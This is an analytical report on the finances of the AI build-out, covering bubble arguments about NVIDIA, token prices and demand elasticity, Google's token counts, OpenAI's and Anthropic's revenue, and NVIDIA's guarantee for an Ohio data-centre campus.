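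A figure isn't impossible to reach just because it would be a record. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares the same 3.6% with a peak of 2.2% for the railways, which makes AI look rather less extraordinary. Parekh expects the $10 trillion build-out to be completed, but more slowly.

Roach's other reasons are more persuasive because they concern money and permission to build. He says the cash flow of the five leading hyperscalers is turning negative this year, although Ma reported in October that Microsoft's was still positive. Alphabet borrowed more than $75 billion, net of repayments, in the first nine months of 2026, compared with about $11 billion a year earlier. Roach also thinks AI is taking business from its search engine. On 3 November, voters passed 40 of 41 local measures to restrict data centres. The forecasting firm Oxford Economics considers a nationwide pause unlikely, but local refusals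 can still delay many projects.

Roach also describes a talk by Thomas Sargent, a Nobel laureate in economics. Sargent calculated the revenue that hyperscalers would need to justify the $10 trillion, and found the amount unrealistically large. His argument is much the same as Perkins's about the 14-fold increase, but he used a different method.

NVIDIA's growth could stall even if Roach is only partly right. Perkins puts American technology companies' investment in AI at about $1 trillion a year already. At that rate, the industry would spend $7 trillion in seven years and could complete 70% of the build-out without raising its annual spending. NVIDIA would then need higher prices or a larger share of that spending to grow.

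Some projections already resemble a stall. In one that Ma reported, the five largest hyperscalers invest just under $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in each of the next four years. Their spending would grow about 25% in 2027 and then stay flat through 2030. Kress, by contrast, expects them to spend $1.3 trillion in 2027.

### Zitron's case against NVIDIA

In *The NVIDIA Bubble*, Ed Zitron (2026), who writes a newsletter critical of the technology industry, focuses on where NVIDIA's past sales came from. He draws on a May report by Culper Research, which alleged that at least 20% of NVIDIA's fiscal 2026 sales, more than $43 billion, came from selling through China, to which the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips. He also cites press reports that one reseller, Megaspeed, handled nearly $12 billion of illegal chip sales between March 2024 and June 2025, and he believes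 it was only part of a larger trade.

Culper is a short seller, which profits when a company's share price falls, and its figure is far above any in the press reports. Zitron's forecasts also need some caution. Less than a week before NVIDIA's board reinstated Huang, Zitron wrote that Huang was not coming back.

If Culper is right, stricter enforcement could cost NVIDIA sales equal to about 10% of its expected fiscal 2027 revenue. NVIDIA could probably sell those chips to other customers while some are still waiting for them, but it couldn't in a downturn. However, the allegation is in tension with the recycling argument, because buyers who go to such lengths to get around export controls must want the chips badly.

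### Demand that arrives late

Richard Saperstein, chief investment officer at the investment firm Treasury Partners, thinks slower spending would be good for the AI boom. Croucher reports that he expects it to "extend the cycle over a longer time period" and leave hyperscalers with more cash. Usage would have time to catch up with the data centres already built, and hyperscalers could pay for more of the next ones from revenue instead of debt.

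A longer cycle could still hurt NVIDIA. If customers spread a planned two-year purchase of 100 chips over four years, NVIDIA would sell the same number of chips, but its annual sales would halve. The same slowdown could improve Google's finances, because Google buys chips and would keep more of its cash in the meantime.

Ed Yardeni, a veteran market strategist, makes a more optimistic version of the argument. According to Ma, he believes that scarce capital, electricity shortages and political opposition will make the boom more durable by forcing companies to choose projects carefully. He expects hyperscalers to keep spending, while AI clouds with weaker finances may have to cut back. Oxford Economics says a slower build-out would also ease inflation and take some pressure off long-term interest rates. That would make later data centres cheaper to finance.

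The ECB warns that even if AI transforms the world economy, a boom built on debt may end in overbuilding, wasted capital and losses for lenders, as the telecoms boom of the 1990s did. Builders have to guess demand years ahead, and several may be building for the same customers. Those who borrowed must make their loan payments on schedule even if the customers haven't arrived.

The ECB estimates that eight large AI companies have more than $4 trillion of commitments that don't appear as debts on their balance sheets (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). In its downside case, if earnings disappointed, the debt behind the build-out would gradually appear on those balance sheets and the companies' credit ratings would suffer. They would then find it harder to borrow just when they needed to wait for demand.

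In *Forecasting the AI bubble* (2026), Dave Vellante, an analyst at the technology site SiliconANGLE, argues that the bubble will burst if the compute shortage ends before use and cash flow have caught up. He says this hasn't happened yet because shortages of memory chips, power and building sites slow construction, which delays the industry in finding out whether it has built too much.

Lenders were already more cautious by the autumn. AI companies around the world issued $113 billion of debt in June and only $23 billion in September, according to Parekh. NVIDIA's sales kept growing through October, which is mildly reassuring, but many buyers had arranged the money for those chips months before, so tighter lending may not have affected NVIDIA yet.

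### A lasting drop or a dip

In the first months of a downturn, recycled revenue would be hard to tell from demand that arrives late, because in either case AI clouds would default, lenders would pull back and customers would cancel chip orders. The two cases would differ in what AI's users did next.

If Perkins is right, AI use would shrink along with investment. Start-ups would run out of money and buy fewer tokens, and the labs would rent less compute. With few outside customers to fill the idle data centres, NVIDIA's market would stay smaller for years.

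If demand is merely late, use would keep growing through the slump and absorb the spare capacity. Suppose the industry had 50% more compute than it needed and stopped adding to it. Use growing at 40% a year would catch up in about 15 months, while use growing at 15% would take nearly three years. For the slump to last only a year or two, use would have to keep growing fairly rapidly after the boom ended. In *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*, Minevich (2026) is optimistic about AI itself but expects a wave of distressed and underused data-centre projects from 2028 to 2031, which would be a longer slump than that.

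Perkins mentions that a recession might push companies to cut costs by automating work with AI, which would bring his scenario closer to a dip. He says that large-scale automation based on the internet came during the 2009 recession, not in the boom years. A lack of outside customers helped cause the crash in his scenario, and businesses automating with AI would become those customers.

Even a very large fall in revenue might not take NVIDIA below its present size. Its forecast implies revenue of $740 billion in fiscal 2028. If that fell 40% the next year, to $444 billion, it would still be slightly more than the company expects for fiscal 2027. Sales could pass $740 billion again within a few years if demand were merely late, but they might stay near $444 billion or keep falling if the earlier revenue had been recycled.

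### The November sell-off

NVIDIA's shares reached a record on 6 October 2026, then lost more than 30% of their value, nearly $2 trillion, in under six weeks. The worst week for technology shares as a whole ended on 20 November. The Nasdaq fell 10% that week, its steepest weekly fall since 2020, and the companies in the index lost more than $4 trillion, according to Croucher. The following Monday, American stock futures rebounded sharply, and NVIDIA's shares soared on news of Huang's return.

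Orders showed no sign of a matching fall. NVIDIA raised its growth forecast that same week, and customers' need for chips probably didn't change much over the weekend before the rebound.

Share prices can move this far without any change in sales because investors are paying for profits many years ahead. In a simple textbook formula, a share is worth next year's payment to shareholders divided by the difference between the return they require and the growth they expect. A share that will pay $5, with a required return of 9% and expected growth of 4%, is worth $5 ÷ 0.05, or $100. Its value falls to about $91 if either the required return rises to 9.5% or expected growth falls to 3.5%.

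In November, investors had reasons to change both numbers. Ten-year US government bonds were yielding nearly 5% and the Federal Reserve was still raising interest rates, so shares had to offer a better return to compete. With Anthropic's listing, investors had to decide what they would pay for an AI company, and Huang's departure raised doubts about NVIDIA specifically. The price alone can't show how much of the fall came from each.

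Investors may still have been right to expect less. Masoni (2026) reported in *Analysis-Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* that some had been preparing for slower hyperscaler spending since at least July. NVIDIA's sales kept rising in the months after that, so those investors were either early or wrong.

A fall in share prices can also reduce orders later. Companies that sell new shares to pay for data centres raise less money per share, and Meta alone was planning in October to raise $95 billion this way. Lenders may also charge more if they see falling share prices as a sign that borrowers are in trouble. NVIDIA's latest reported quarter ended on 25 October, before most of the fall, so any lost sales would appear only in later results.

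## Whether more tokens mean more revenue

Optimists and sceptics about AI's finances mostly agree that people and software use far more tokens than they did a year ago, but they disagree about what the extra tokens are worth. Token use can rise without increasing revenue if prices fall fast enough, and without the industry needing more chips if chips speed up enough.

### Two formulas

A company that sells tokens earns

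*revenue = number of tokens × average price per token*

If the price halves, use has to double for revenue to stand still. If the price falls by 90%, use has to rise tenfold.

To produce those tokens, the company or its cloud provider needs

*chips = tokens per second ÷ (tokens per second per chip × share of time in use)*

Suppose users request a million tokens a second, each chip can produce 1,000 a second, and the average chip is busy half the time. The operator needs 1,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 0.5), or 2,000 chips. If requests then quadruple while each chip's output doubles, the number of chips needed only doubles, to 4,000. If the operator also keeps its chips busy 80% of the time, it needs 2,500.

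The price elasticity of demand connects the two formulas. With an elasticity of *e*, halving the price multiplies use by 2^*e* and revenue by 2^(*e*−1), so a price cut raises revenue if *e* is above one. The same threshold applies to the number of chips needed if competition forces sellers to pass on all their savings. When each chip's output doubles, the price halves, and the number of chips needed is also multiplied by 2^(*e*−1). When greater efficiency increases the total use of a resource, economists call it the *Jevons paradox*, after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed it with steam engines and coal.

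Sellers may keep some of the savings instead of lowering prices. Google would then earn a better margin on each token. This would be worse for NVIDIA, because use would grow less while each chip still did more work.

Prices can also fall faster than chips improve. *A Techno-Economic Framework for Cost Modeling and Revenue Opportunities* (2026) models revenue from selling tokens generated with spare chip capacity in mobile phone networks. If prices fell exactly as fast as efficiency improved, weekly revenue rose for about 92 weeks as the spare capacity filled up, then stayed at about $8,750. If prices fell any faster, revenue declined from the first week, and if they fell twice as fast as efficiency improved, revenue was close to zero by the end of the period.

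### Google's token counts

Google publishes more about its token use than most companies. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2025) looked for a comparable series from other cloud companies and couldn't find one. But Google publishes two counts, and people often mix them up.

The larger count covers tokens processed across Google's products, including AI answers in Search that nobody pays for directly. Pichai (2026) gave the figures for May of 2024, 2025 and 2026 in *I/O 2026*, and Tunguz collected two from in between. The smaller count covers customers' use of Google's own models through its APIs. Google reports it per minute, and the table converts it to tokens per 30-day month. Rijo has tracked this count since the third quarter of 2025.

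| Period | All Google products, tokens a month | Google's model APIs, tokens a month |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 9.7 trillion | |
| May 2025 | 480 trillion | |
| July 2025 | 980 trillion | |
| Third quarter 2025 | | 300 trillion |
| October 2025 | 1,300 trillion | |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | | 430 trillion |
| First quarter 2026 | | 690 trillion |
| May 2026 | 3,200 trillion | 820 trillion |
| Second quarter 2026 | | 950 trillion |
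| Third quarter 2026 | | 1,400 trillion |

The latest API figure, 1,400 trillion (1.4 quadrillion), is close to the October 2025 total for all products. API use more than quadrupled in a year, but putting the two figures in one series would make it look as if Google's use had barely grown.

The larger count doubled between May and July 2025, then rose only about 10% a month until October. Tunguz suggested possible reasons for the slowdown, including a shortage of data centres, limits on free users and more efficient software. Growth then picked up slightly, to an average of about 14% a month between October and May.

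The larger count is a poor guide to revenue because Google can raise it by changing its own products. AI Overviews, the AI answers at the top of search results, had more than 2.5 billion monthly users by May 2026, and most of them presumably came to search rather than to use AI. Google also makes no sale when its own programmers use tokens, and Pichai said their daily use rose from half a trillion in March to more than three trillion in May.

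Customers' API use made up about a quarter of the larger count in May, if that count includes API traffic, as it seems to. This use is the part most closely tied to token sales. But the API figure leaves out customers' use of other companies' models through Google Cloud, such as Anthropic's Claude, which also earns Google money.

API use rose from 7 billion tokens a minute to nearly 32 billion in a year, so the average price per token would have had to fall by about 78% to keep revenue from growing. Google cut the cost of serving Gemini by about the same percentage during 2025, according to Pichai in the *Q4 earnings call*, though the two periods only partly overlap. These figures suggest that if Google passed a year's savings on to customers in full, it could serve more than four times as many tokens for about the same revenue.

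### Falling prices and what customers pay

Token prices have fallen sharply by one measure but barely by another. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied several hundred models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy tokens from many companies. They grouped the models by their scores on standard tests and tracked the lowest price in each group. For models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, the lowest price fell by a factor of 1,000 in two years.

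Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* gives a slower decline in the price of a given level of ability. The price fell about 90% in the first 16 months, or about 82% a year, compared with 97% a year for the thousandfold fall. The difference may be partly because Demirer and colleagues tracked the cheapest model, whoever made it. By either estimate, the price has been falling extremely fast.

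But customers moved to better models as they came out, and the average price paid on OpenRouter stayed roughly constant through 2025, at about $1 per million tokens sent to a model and $2 to $4 per million tokens it produced. Developers of the leading models usually keep a model's price fixed and charge about the same for its successor.

Revenue depends on the average price customers actually pay. That price held steady, so token revenue on OpenRouter probably grew almost as fast as use did in 2025, which supports the optimists. Chip sales may benefit too, because better models often need more computing per token.

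Prices may still have fallen somewhat despite the steady average, because OpenRouter's data didn't show discounts for *cached* tokens, which a model has already processed and can reuse. Many companies charge much less for these tokens, and an agent that rereads the same instructions at every step could generate many of them.

More recently, the average price paid per token has started to fall. YipitData, a data company, found that it was about 15% lower on OpenRouter at the end of March 2026 than at the start of the year, as developers moved to cheaper models. If it fell by 15% every quarter, it would fall by 48% in a year. Google's API use grew by about 60% in the first quarter of 2026, so if its customers had also paid 15% less per token, its revenue from them would still have risen by 36%.

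### Token counts and Google's revenue

Prices differ so much between models that revenue is hard to estimate from a token count alone. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) lists prices from $0.15 per million tokens for GPT-4o mini to $15 for Claude Opus. At those prices, a trillion tokens could bring in anywhere from $150,000 to $15 million.

Critics have accused Google of using token counts to distract from missing revenue figures. *Google leans on token metrics, not revenue, adding to bubble talk*, an article on the technology site The Decoder, examined Google's statement that 150 large customers had each used around a trillion tokens in a year. Even at Google's highest price, $15 per million tokens, that usage would bring in only $2.25 billion. Allowing for cheaper models and discounts, The Decoder estimated $450 million to $600 million, or about 1% of Google Cloud's expected revenue for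 2025.

The Decoder was right that the token count revealed little about revenue, but it probably greatly underestimated Google's total token sales. It left out every smaller customer and assumed that each of the 150 customers used exactly a trillion tokens. Google has since described a trillion as a minimum. Pichai (2026) said in the *Q1 2026 earnings call* that 330 customers had passed one trillion tokens in twelve months and 35 had reached ten trillion. Google's APIs were handling 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025. Even half that rate over a year would come to about 1,800 trillion tokens, 12 times the 150 trillion in The Decoder's calculation.

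The same method gives a much larger figure now. At nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, Google's APIs would process about 4.2 quadrillion tokens in a quarter. The average price per token is unknown, so the possible revenue covers a wide range.

| Assumed average price per million tokens | Revenue in the quarter | Share of Google Cloud's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $2.1bn | 7% |
| $1 | $4.2bn | 14% |
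| $3 | $12.7bn | 41% |

The Decoder's estimate implied a price of $3 to $4. That seems too high for today's traffic, because Google says demand is especially strong for Flash, its cheaper line of models.

Google Cloud's revenue has since doubled, which is the obvious reply to The Decoder. Xinhua reported that Cloud's operating income also rose, from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion over the year. Customers are clearly paying Google a lot more, though these figures don't show what they are buying.

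Much of Google Cloud's revenue growth may not come from tokens. If the average price had been $1 in both years, API sales would have grown by about $3.3 billion, or roughly a fifth of Cloud's increase. The rest would have come from Cloud's other products, such as rented chips. Pichai has said that revenue from products built on Google's generative models grew nearly 400% in the fourth quarter of 2025 and nearly 800% in the first quarter of 2026, but he gave no dollar amounts. Rijo notes that Alphabet also gave no revenue figure for the Gemini app in its latest results. Google has answered the claim that AI isn't bringing in money, but it hasn't shown how much of that money comes from tokens.

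### Measured price elasticity

The effect of price on use is hard to measure because better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular. A simple comparison of price and use could make it look as if customers didn't mind high prices.

Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by studying *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Several companies often sell access to the same open-weight model at different prices. The researchers compared each company's price with the number of tokens it sold each day, using 32,539 observations. They made three estimates, each with stricter controls than the last. The last column of the table shows the effect of halving the price under each estimate.

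| What the comparison allows for | Elasticity | Change in revenue if the price halves |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.55 | −27% |
| Date and model | 1.08 | +6% |
| Each model's demand on each day, and lasting differences between sellers | 1.11 | +8% |

The first estimate is the least reliable, because it doesn't allow for differences in model quality. The researchers prefer the third, but it has a wide margin of error, from roughly 0.7 to 1.5. Halving the price could therefore reduce a seller's revenue by 20% or increase it by 45%.

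Even an elasticity of 1.11 would not mean that lower prices increase the industry's revenue. Suppose two companies sell the same model and each sells 100 tokens a day. One cuts its price by 10% and sells 11 more tokens a day, nine taken from its rival and two from new demand. That company's elasticity is about 1.1. But total use rises by only 1% while the average price falls by about 5%, so the market's elasticity is about 0.2.

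Demirer and colleagues conclude that price cuts probably don't increase total spending in the short run. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also found that overall demand responded weakly to price. But it found some evidence of the Jevons paradox among cheap, fast models, which people started using for many more tasks.

New releases show a similar difference between kinds of model. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it replaced the previous Sonnet almost token for token. Google's cheaper Gemini 2.0 Flash, released the same month, seemed to add to total use without taking much from other models.

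All of this evidence comes from a small and unusual part of the market. Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the world's inference. Its customers are disproportionately start-ups and app developers, and nearly half of its recent use was for programming. Its software can also send requests to the cheapest seller automatically, which makes customers look more sensitive to price than they are.

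The response could also be much larger over several years. A company might ignore a price cut this week but build a new product around cheap tokens next year. Demirer and colleagues accept that this may have contributed to the huge growth in use. But comparing the fall in prices with the rise in tokens wouldn't give a reliable long-run elasticity, because models also improved and gained users over the same period. Use on OpenRouter grew rapidly in 2025 while the average price stayed flat, so falling prices can't have been the only cause.

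### More tokens for each task

Token use has also grown because newer models use more tokens on each task. *Reasoning* models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and customers usually pay for that text even if they never see it. Agents use even more tokens.

Estimates of how many more tokens an agent uses than a chatbot vary widely. The investment bank Goldman Sachs describes an agent's work as 10, 20 or 50 times larger than a chatbot request. The fund manager William Blair (2026) puts the difference at thousands of times, with hundreds of tokens for a simple chatbot request and millions for a multistep agent task. The two firms may have different tasks in mind, since booking a restaurant takes far fewer steps than rewriting a large program.

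At an average price of $2 per million tokens, a 500-token answer costs a tenth of a cent, and a task that uses two million tokens costs $4. A business would happily pay $4 to fix a serious bug but would be less willing to pay that for every email.

Growth in tokens per task can offset a fall in the price per token. If the price drops by 90%, a customer's bill stays the same when a task uses ten times as many tokens, and rises fivefold when it uses 50 times as many. The research firm Gartner has warned that even a 90% fall in the cost of inference won't make AI cheaper for businesses, because agents will use more tokens and AI companies are unlikely to pass on all their savings (as reported in *The AI economy could crash on mounting chip costs*, Lichtenberg and Kumar, 2026).

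An agent that tries five times before it succeeds uses more tokens than one that succeeds at once. This is good for AI companies' revenue as long as customers accept the larger bills, but it also means that a rising token count doesn't show whether customers are getting more done.

### Business budgets for tokens

Some businesses have already spent more than they planned. Lichtenberg and Kumar report that Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, a rate that would cost three times the budget over a full year. They also report that Microsoft cancelled most of its direct licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, after employees' use grew very large. They see this as an early sign that companies will cap their spending. That may be right, but Microsoft sells its own coding assistant, so it had another reason to drop a competitor's.

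Pichai told developers in May that many companies were "already blowing through their annual token budgets", and offered a cheaper model as the solution. He said the largest users process about a trillion tokens a day and could save more than $1 billion a year by moving 80% of their work from other leading models to Gemini 3.5 Flash. That is a saving of about $3.40 per million tokens moved. Google would gain revenue from customers who switched from its rivals, but the industry's total revenue would fall unless customers spent the savings on more AI.

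If a company spends a fixed $10 million a year on tokens, a lower price gets it more tokens but brings the seller the same $10 million. The company's price elasticity of demand is exactly one, so revenue from such customers grows only when they raise their budgets.

Google's Cloud customers do seem to have been raising their spending. Existing customers were exceeding their initial commitments by more than 30% at the end of 2025 and by 45% a quarter later. Pichai (2026) reported in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that the figure had reached more than 50%, and that nearly 500 customers had each used more than a trillion tokens in the past year. The percentages cover all Cloud services, and some customers may simply have made low commitments. But they make a general cutback unlikely, at least up to July.

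Businesses can also move to open-weight models, which Demirer and colleagues estimate cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores. So far most customers haven't moved. Open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, but fell back to 25% by December. Nagle and Yue found that closed models handled 80% of tokens on average despite costing six times as much. Customers may care about reliability and privacy, or closed models may be better in ways the tests don't measure.

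A large move to open-weight models would still cost the industry a lot of revenue. Suppose the same number of tokens costs $6 from closed models and $1 from open ones, and closed models supply 80% of the tokens used. The average price is $5. If closed models' share fell to 50%, the average would be $3.50, and token use would have to grow by 43% to keep revenue the same.

The companies that develop closed models would lose the most if customers switched to cheaper open-weight models. Open-weight models also run on rented chips, so some of the difference in price comes out of developers' margins rather than spending on compute. NVIDIA might lose little if the new model needed about as much computing as the old one, and Google Cloud could still rent out the chips.

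Changes in how AI companies charge may make customers more careful about how many tokens they use. William Blair points to Anthropic's move towards charging by the token on top of flat subscriptions. Under a flat fee, an employee can leave an agent running all night at no extra cost to the employer. Once the employer pays for each token, some of that use will bring in new revenue and some will stop.

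### Goldman Sachs's forecast for 2030

In May 2026 Goldman Sachs forecast that the world would use 120 quadrillion tokens a month by 2030, 24 times as many as in 2026. Its analysts simulated agents doing common jobs, such as arranging travel or answering customer service calls, and counted the tokens the agents used.

Most of the forecast growth in tokens comes from longer tasks. Digital Citizen's *Goldman Sachs expects agentic AI to drive a huge jump* reports that the bank expects AI queries to rise less than fivefold, from 5 billion in 2025 to 23 billion in 2030. Goldman's token forecast starts at 1.7 quadrillion a month in mid-2025, according to the investment research site I/O Fund, and its 2030 figure is about 70 times that. The average query would therefore use about 15 times as many tokens as in 2025.

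Agents account for about 101 quadrillion of the 120 quadrillion tokens. If they used half as many as Goldman expects, the total would be about 70 quadrillion, or 14 times the 2026 level.

A 24-fold rise in tokens over four years would add nothing to revenue if the average price fell by 96%, or about 55% a year. With a 14-fold rise, a price fall of 48% a year would have the same effect, and OpenRouter's average price was falling at that rate in early 2026.

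Goldman's estimate of token use in 2026 may be too low. A 24-fold rise to 120 quadrillion tokens a month implies that the whole world was using about 5 quadrillion a month in 2026, but Google alone was processing 3.2 quadrillion in May. That would give Google nearly two-thirds of the world's tokens, which is probably too high. I/O Fund puts current use at about 11 quadrillion a month. If that is correct, reaching 120 quadrillion would take only an 11-fold rise, and a smaller fall in price would be enough to keep revenue from growing.

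Goldman doesn't expect prices to fall nearly that fast. According to the Danish site ugebrev.dk, Goldman thinks prices for the leading models are levelling out or, in some cases, rising, while the cost of computing each token falls by about 60% to 70% a year. AI companies and cloud providers would keep the difference. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Predicts AI Agents Will Increase Tech Cash Flow* quotes Goldman analyst Jim Schneider calling this a "margin inflection".

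William Blair argues that token prices may have to rise. It compares AI companies with Uber, which charged too little for rides while gaining customers and later raised its fares. But riders had few alternatives to Uber and Lyft, whereas OpenRouter's customers could choose from 90 companies selling inference by December 2025, up from 27 about a year earlier. Competition among so many sellers makes it harder to keep prices well above costs, except for clearly better models.

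If token prices fell as fast as Goldman expects costs to fall, token revenue would shrink despite the 24-fold increase in use. If prices fell 60% a year for four years, they would end at 2.56% of their starting level, and revenue would be 24 × 2.56%, or about 61% of its 2026 level. If they fell 70% a year, revenue would be about 19% of its 2026 level.

NVIDIA's inference sales could shrink even if token prices hold up, because Goldman's figures for tokens and costs imply that the world would spend 39% to 81% less on computing tokens in 2030 than in 2026. Google could do very well in that case, since it would sell many more tokens at a much better margin. Actual spending would probably be higher than this, because Goldman's decline in costs may not apply to the larger models that agents use, and developers will also buy chips for training. But for NVIDIA's inference sales to grow on Goldman's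 token forecast, the cost of computing a token would have to fall by less than about 55% a year.

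## Who pays for AI compute

Customers' payments for tokens cover only part of what the AI industry spends on compute. The rest comes partly from the profits of older businesses, such as Google's advertising, and partly from lenders and investors. If AI fell short of expectations, these sources would shrink at different speeds.

### Three sources of money

As an invented example, suppose the AI industry spends $100 on compute. Customers outside the industry provide $30, a hyperscaler's older business provides $40, and lenders and investors provide the remaining $30. Suppose everyone then loses faith in AI's future.

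If AI fell short of expectations, a law firm that uses it to check contracts would still save the same amount of time, so it would probably keep paying. Lenders and investors fund compute only because they expect a return, so they could stop almost at once.

The hyperscaler would still have the $40, because people would still click on its ads, but its managers would have to decide whether to spend the money on data centres, return it to shareholders or save it. Its older business makes it likely to survive a loss of confidence, but doesn't oblige it to keep buying chips. Only the law firm would keep paying whether or not anyone believed in AI's future, though it might cut back in a recession.

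The categories also overlap. When a start-up buys tokens with venture capital, the payment looks like an ordinary sale, but the money came from investors.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 1.7 times as much as OpenAI, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (roughly, "OpenAI is stuck in its growth"; 2026). That puts OpenAI's revenue at about $10 billion.

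OpenAI prefers to report annualised revenue, which was about $50 billion at the end of November. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) explains that this figure combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use OpenAI's products. Four times its third-quarter revenue would be only $40 billion. Rapid sales growth during the quarter explains some of the difference, but the annualised figure is partly a forecast.

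That figure has now been flat for two months. OpenAI's revenue had grown by nearly 50% between the second and third quarters, and in October the company reportedly expected to end the year with annualised revenue of at least $70 billion. Insiders blame the cool reception of GPT-6.2, which it released in November. OpenAI replied that its advertising business was growing rapidly and that it saw new opportunities in areas like cybersecurity. Advertising brings in about $3 billion a year, or 6% of the total, so it would have to grow a great deal to make up the difference.

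OpenAI depends heavily on investors. Landymore puts its operating loss last quarter at $13.5 billion. With revenue of $10 billion, its costs must have been about $23.5 billion, so customers covered roughly 43% of them. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, 80% more than it planned in January, and another $40 billion next year. OpenAI has cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and had raised about $11 billion by 6 November. The full $20 billion would last about six months at next year's rate.

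Anthropic is in a much stronger position. Its cash flow turned positive in the first half of the year, and it then raised $81 billion by listing its shares.

OpenAI's stall is therefore poor evidence that overall demand for AI has stopped growing. Some customers seem to have gone elsewhere. GPT-6.2 accounted for 5.9% of spending on model APIs after its launch, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage two months earlier. If those customers moved to Anthropic or Google, the industry would still need the compute. But contracts and loans depend on particular companies, and NVIDIA has guaranteed far more on OpenAI's behalf than on any other company's.

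### Whether 1% of customers provide 80% of the revenue

Perkins claims that OpenAI and Anthropic get about 80% of their revenue from 1% of their customers. This is hard to check, partly because he doesn't seem to have defined "customer". He published the claim on 22 October, four days before the date on Anthropic's listing prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), so he presumably relied on other information.

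OpenAI's subscriber count allows a rough test of this claim. The company said on 2 December that more than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT. If each of them counts as a customer, the top 1% would be about a million accounts. If those accounts provided 80% of OpenAI's $50 billion, the other 99 million subscribers would pay at most $10 billion a year in total, or about $8.40 a month each. ChatGPT's best-known plan has long cost $20 a month in the United States, though OpenAI also sells cheaper ones. The claim therefore looks doubtful for OpenAI alone.

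Perkins's claim is easier to believe for the two companies together. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue times four is $68 billion, which brings the two companies' combined annual revenue to about $118 billion. The other 99 million subscribers could then pay nearly $20 a month each without contradicting Perkins. But the top 1% would be a million accounts, and their large share of revenue would be unremarkable, since any company that sells to both households and large businesses gets most of its money from the businesses. Those accounts also couldn't be mostly loss-making AI start-ups, as Perkins says, because there aren't nearly that many. He was probably counting only business customers.

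Even if Perkins is right about the 80%, the amount of revenue at risk depends on how much of those customers' money comes from investors. Eighty percent of $118 billion is about $94 billion. If investors provide a sixth of that, about $16 billion is at risk, or 13% of the two companies' revenue. If investors provide half, about $47 billion is at risk, or 40%. Losing 13% would mean a difficult year for the labs, while losing 40% would probably cause some of the data-centre operators that depend on the labs to fail.

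A company that profits from AI can keep paying for it without investors' money, so knowing businesses' returns from AI would settle much of this argument. Bill Birmingham, a managing director at the investment firm Rex Financial, wrote in August that the return on AI for customers was "still unknown". He was worried because NVIDIA had been raising its prices by about 15%, and customers who don't know whether AI is profitable for them may not accept higher prices.

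### Cash from older businesses

The largest technology companies could once pay for their data centres out of profits. *Nvidia looked invincible. Now it's showing cracks* (Tully, 2025) puts the combined net profit of Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta at about $350 billion over four quarters, and their spending on AI infrastructure in 2025 at about $330 billion. This year the five largest hyperscalers are spending nearly $800 billion. That figure covers one more company, and profit isn't the same as cash, but spending has clearly outgrown 2025 profits.

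Hyperscalers, which have large older businesses to draw on, still accounted for 52% of NVIDIA's revenue in its latest quarter. AI clouds, industry and enterprise accounted for another 41%. Some companies in this group are very sound, but it also includes AI clouds such as CoreWeave, which has paid as much as 15% interest on some of its borrowing, according to 董.

Hyperscalers can borrow far more cheaply, but their borrowing costs have begun to rise. In a letter to members of the European Parliament, Lagarde (2026), the ECB's president, wrote that their large bond sales had raised these costs in both dollars and euros. The ECB had found only small, temporary effects on similar companies, and investors had absorbed the new bonds smoothly. In early November, the strongest borrowers could still raise money from lenders, at a somewhat higher cost.

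### How the Ohio deal works

NVIDIA's largest guarantee shows how a supplier can help create demand for its own products. SB Energy, a developer, is building a data-centre campus at the PORTS-Pike site in Ohio, which OpenAI will rent under 20-year leases. The first 4.25 gigawatts of capacity will use only NVIDIA equipment, with limited exceptions, according to NVIDIA's description of the terms, quoted in Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2'26–FY'27*.

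The developer needs a huge sum before OpenAI pays any rent. Lenders might hesitate to provide it based on a promise from OpenAI, which loses $13.5 billion a quarter, so NVIDIA has agreed to cover up to $105 billion. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap* describes the agreement as a *residual value guarantee* on the costs of construction, power and transmission. In general, the guarantor promises that a property will be worth at least an agreed amount. If that amount is $100 and the property turns out to be worth $70, the guarantor pays the missing $30.

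NVIDIA also plans to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy itself, according to INDmoney, and it owns a stake in OpenAI, SB Energy's tenant. It would then have money in both companies, in addition to its promise to SB Energy's backers.

In return, NVIDIA expects to sell hardware for the site. It estimates that each generation, about 1.5 million GPUs, could bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. That works out to $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt, a range that includes the $40 billion it quotes for Vera Rubin. Over 20 years, NVIDIA could sell several generations.

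In broad terms, lenders would pay for the buildings because NVIDIA guarantees the lease. Whoever equips the buildings would pay NVIDIA for the chips. OpenAI would rent the equipped buildings with money from its users and its investors, including NVIDIA. If OpenAI pays its rent for long enough, the guarantee shrinks and NVIDIA never has to pay. If OpenAI defaults, NVIDIA may have to cover part of the loss.

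The guarantee mainly gives NVIDIA a customer for the years when chips are no longer scarce, but OpenAI would also be most likely to default in those years. NVIDIA expects a gross margin of about 72% to 73% next year, so the first generation of equipment would earn it at least $108 billion of gross profit, slightly more than the most it could lose on the guarantee. But while chips are scarce, it could sell most of the same equipment to other customers without guaranteeing anything.

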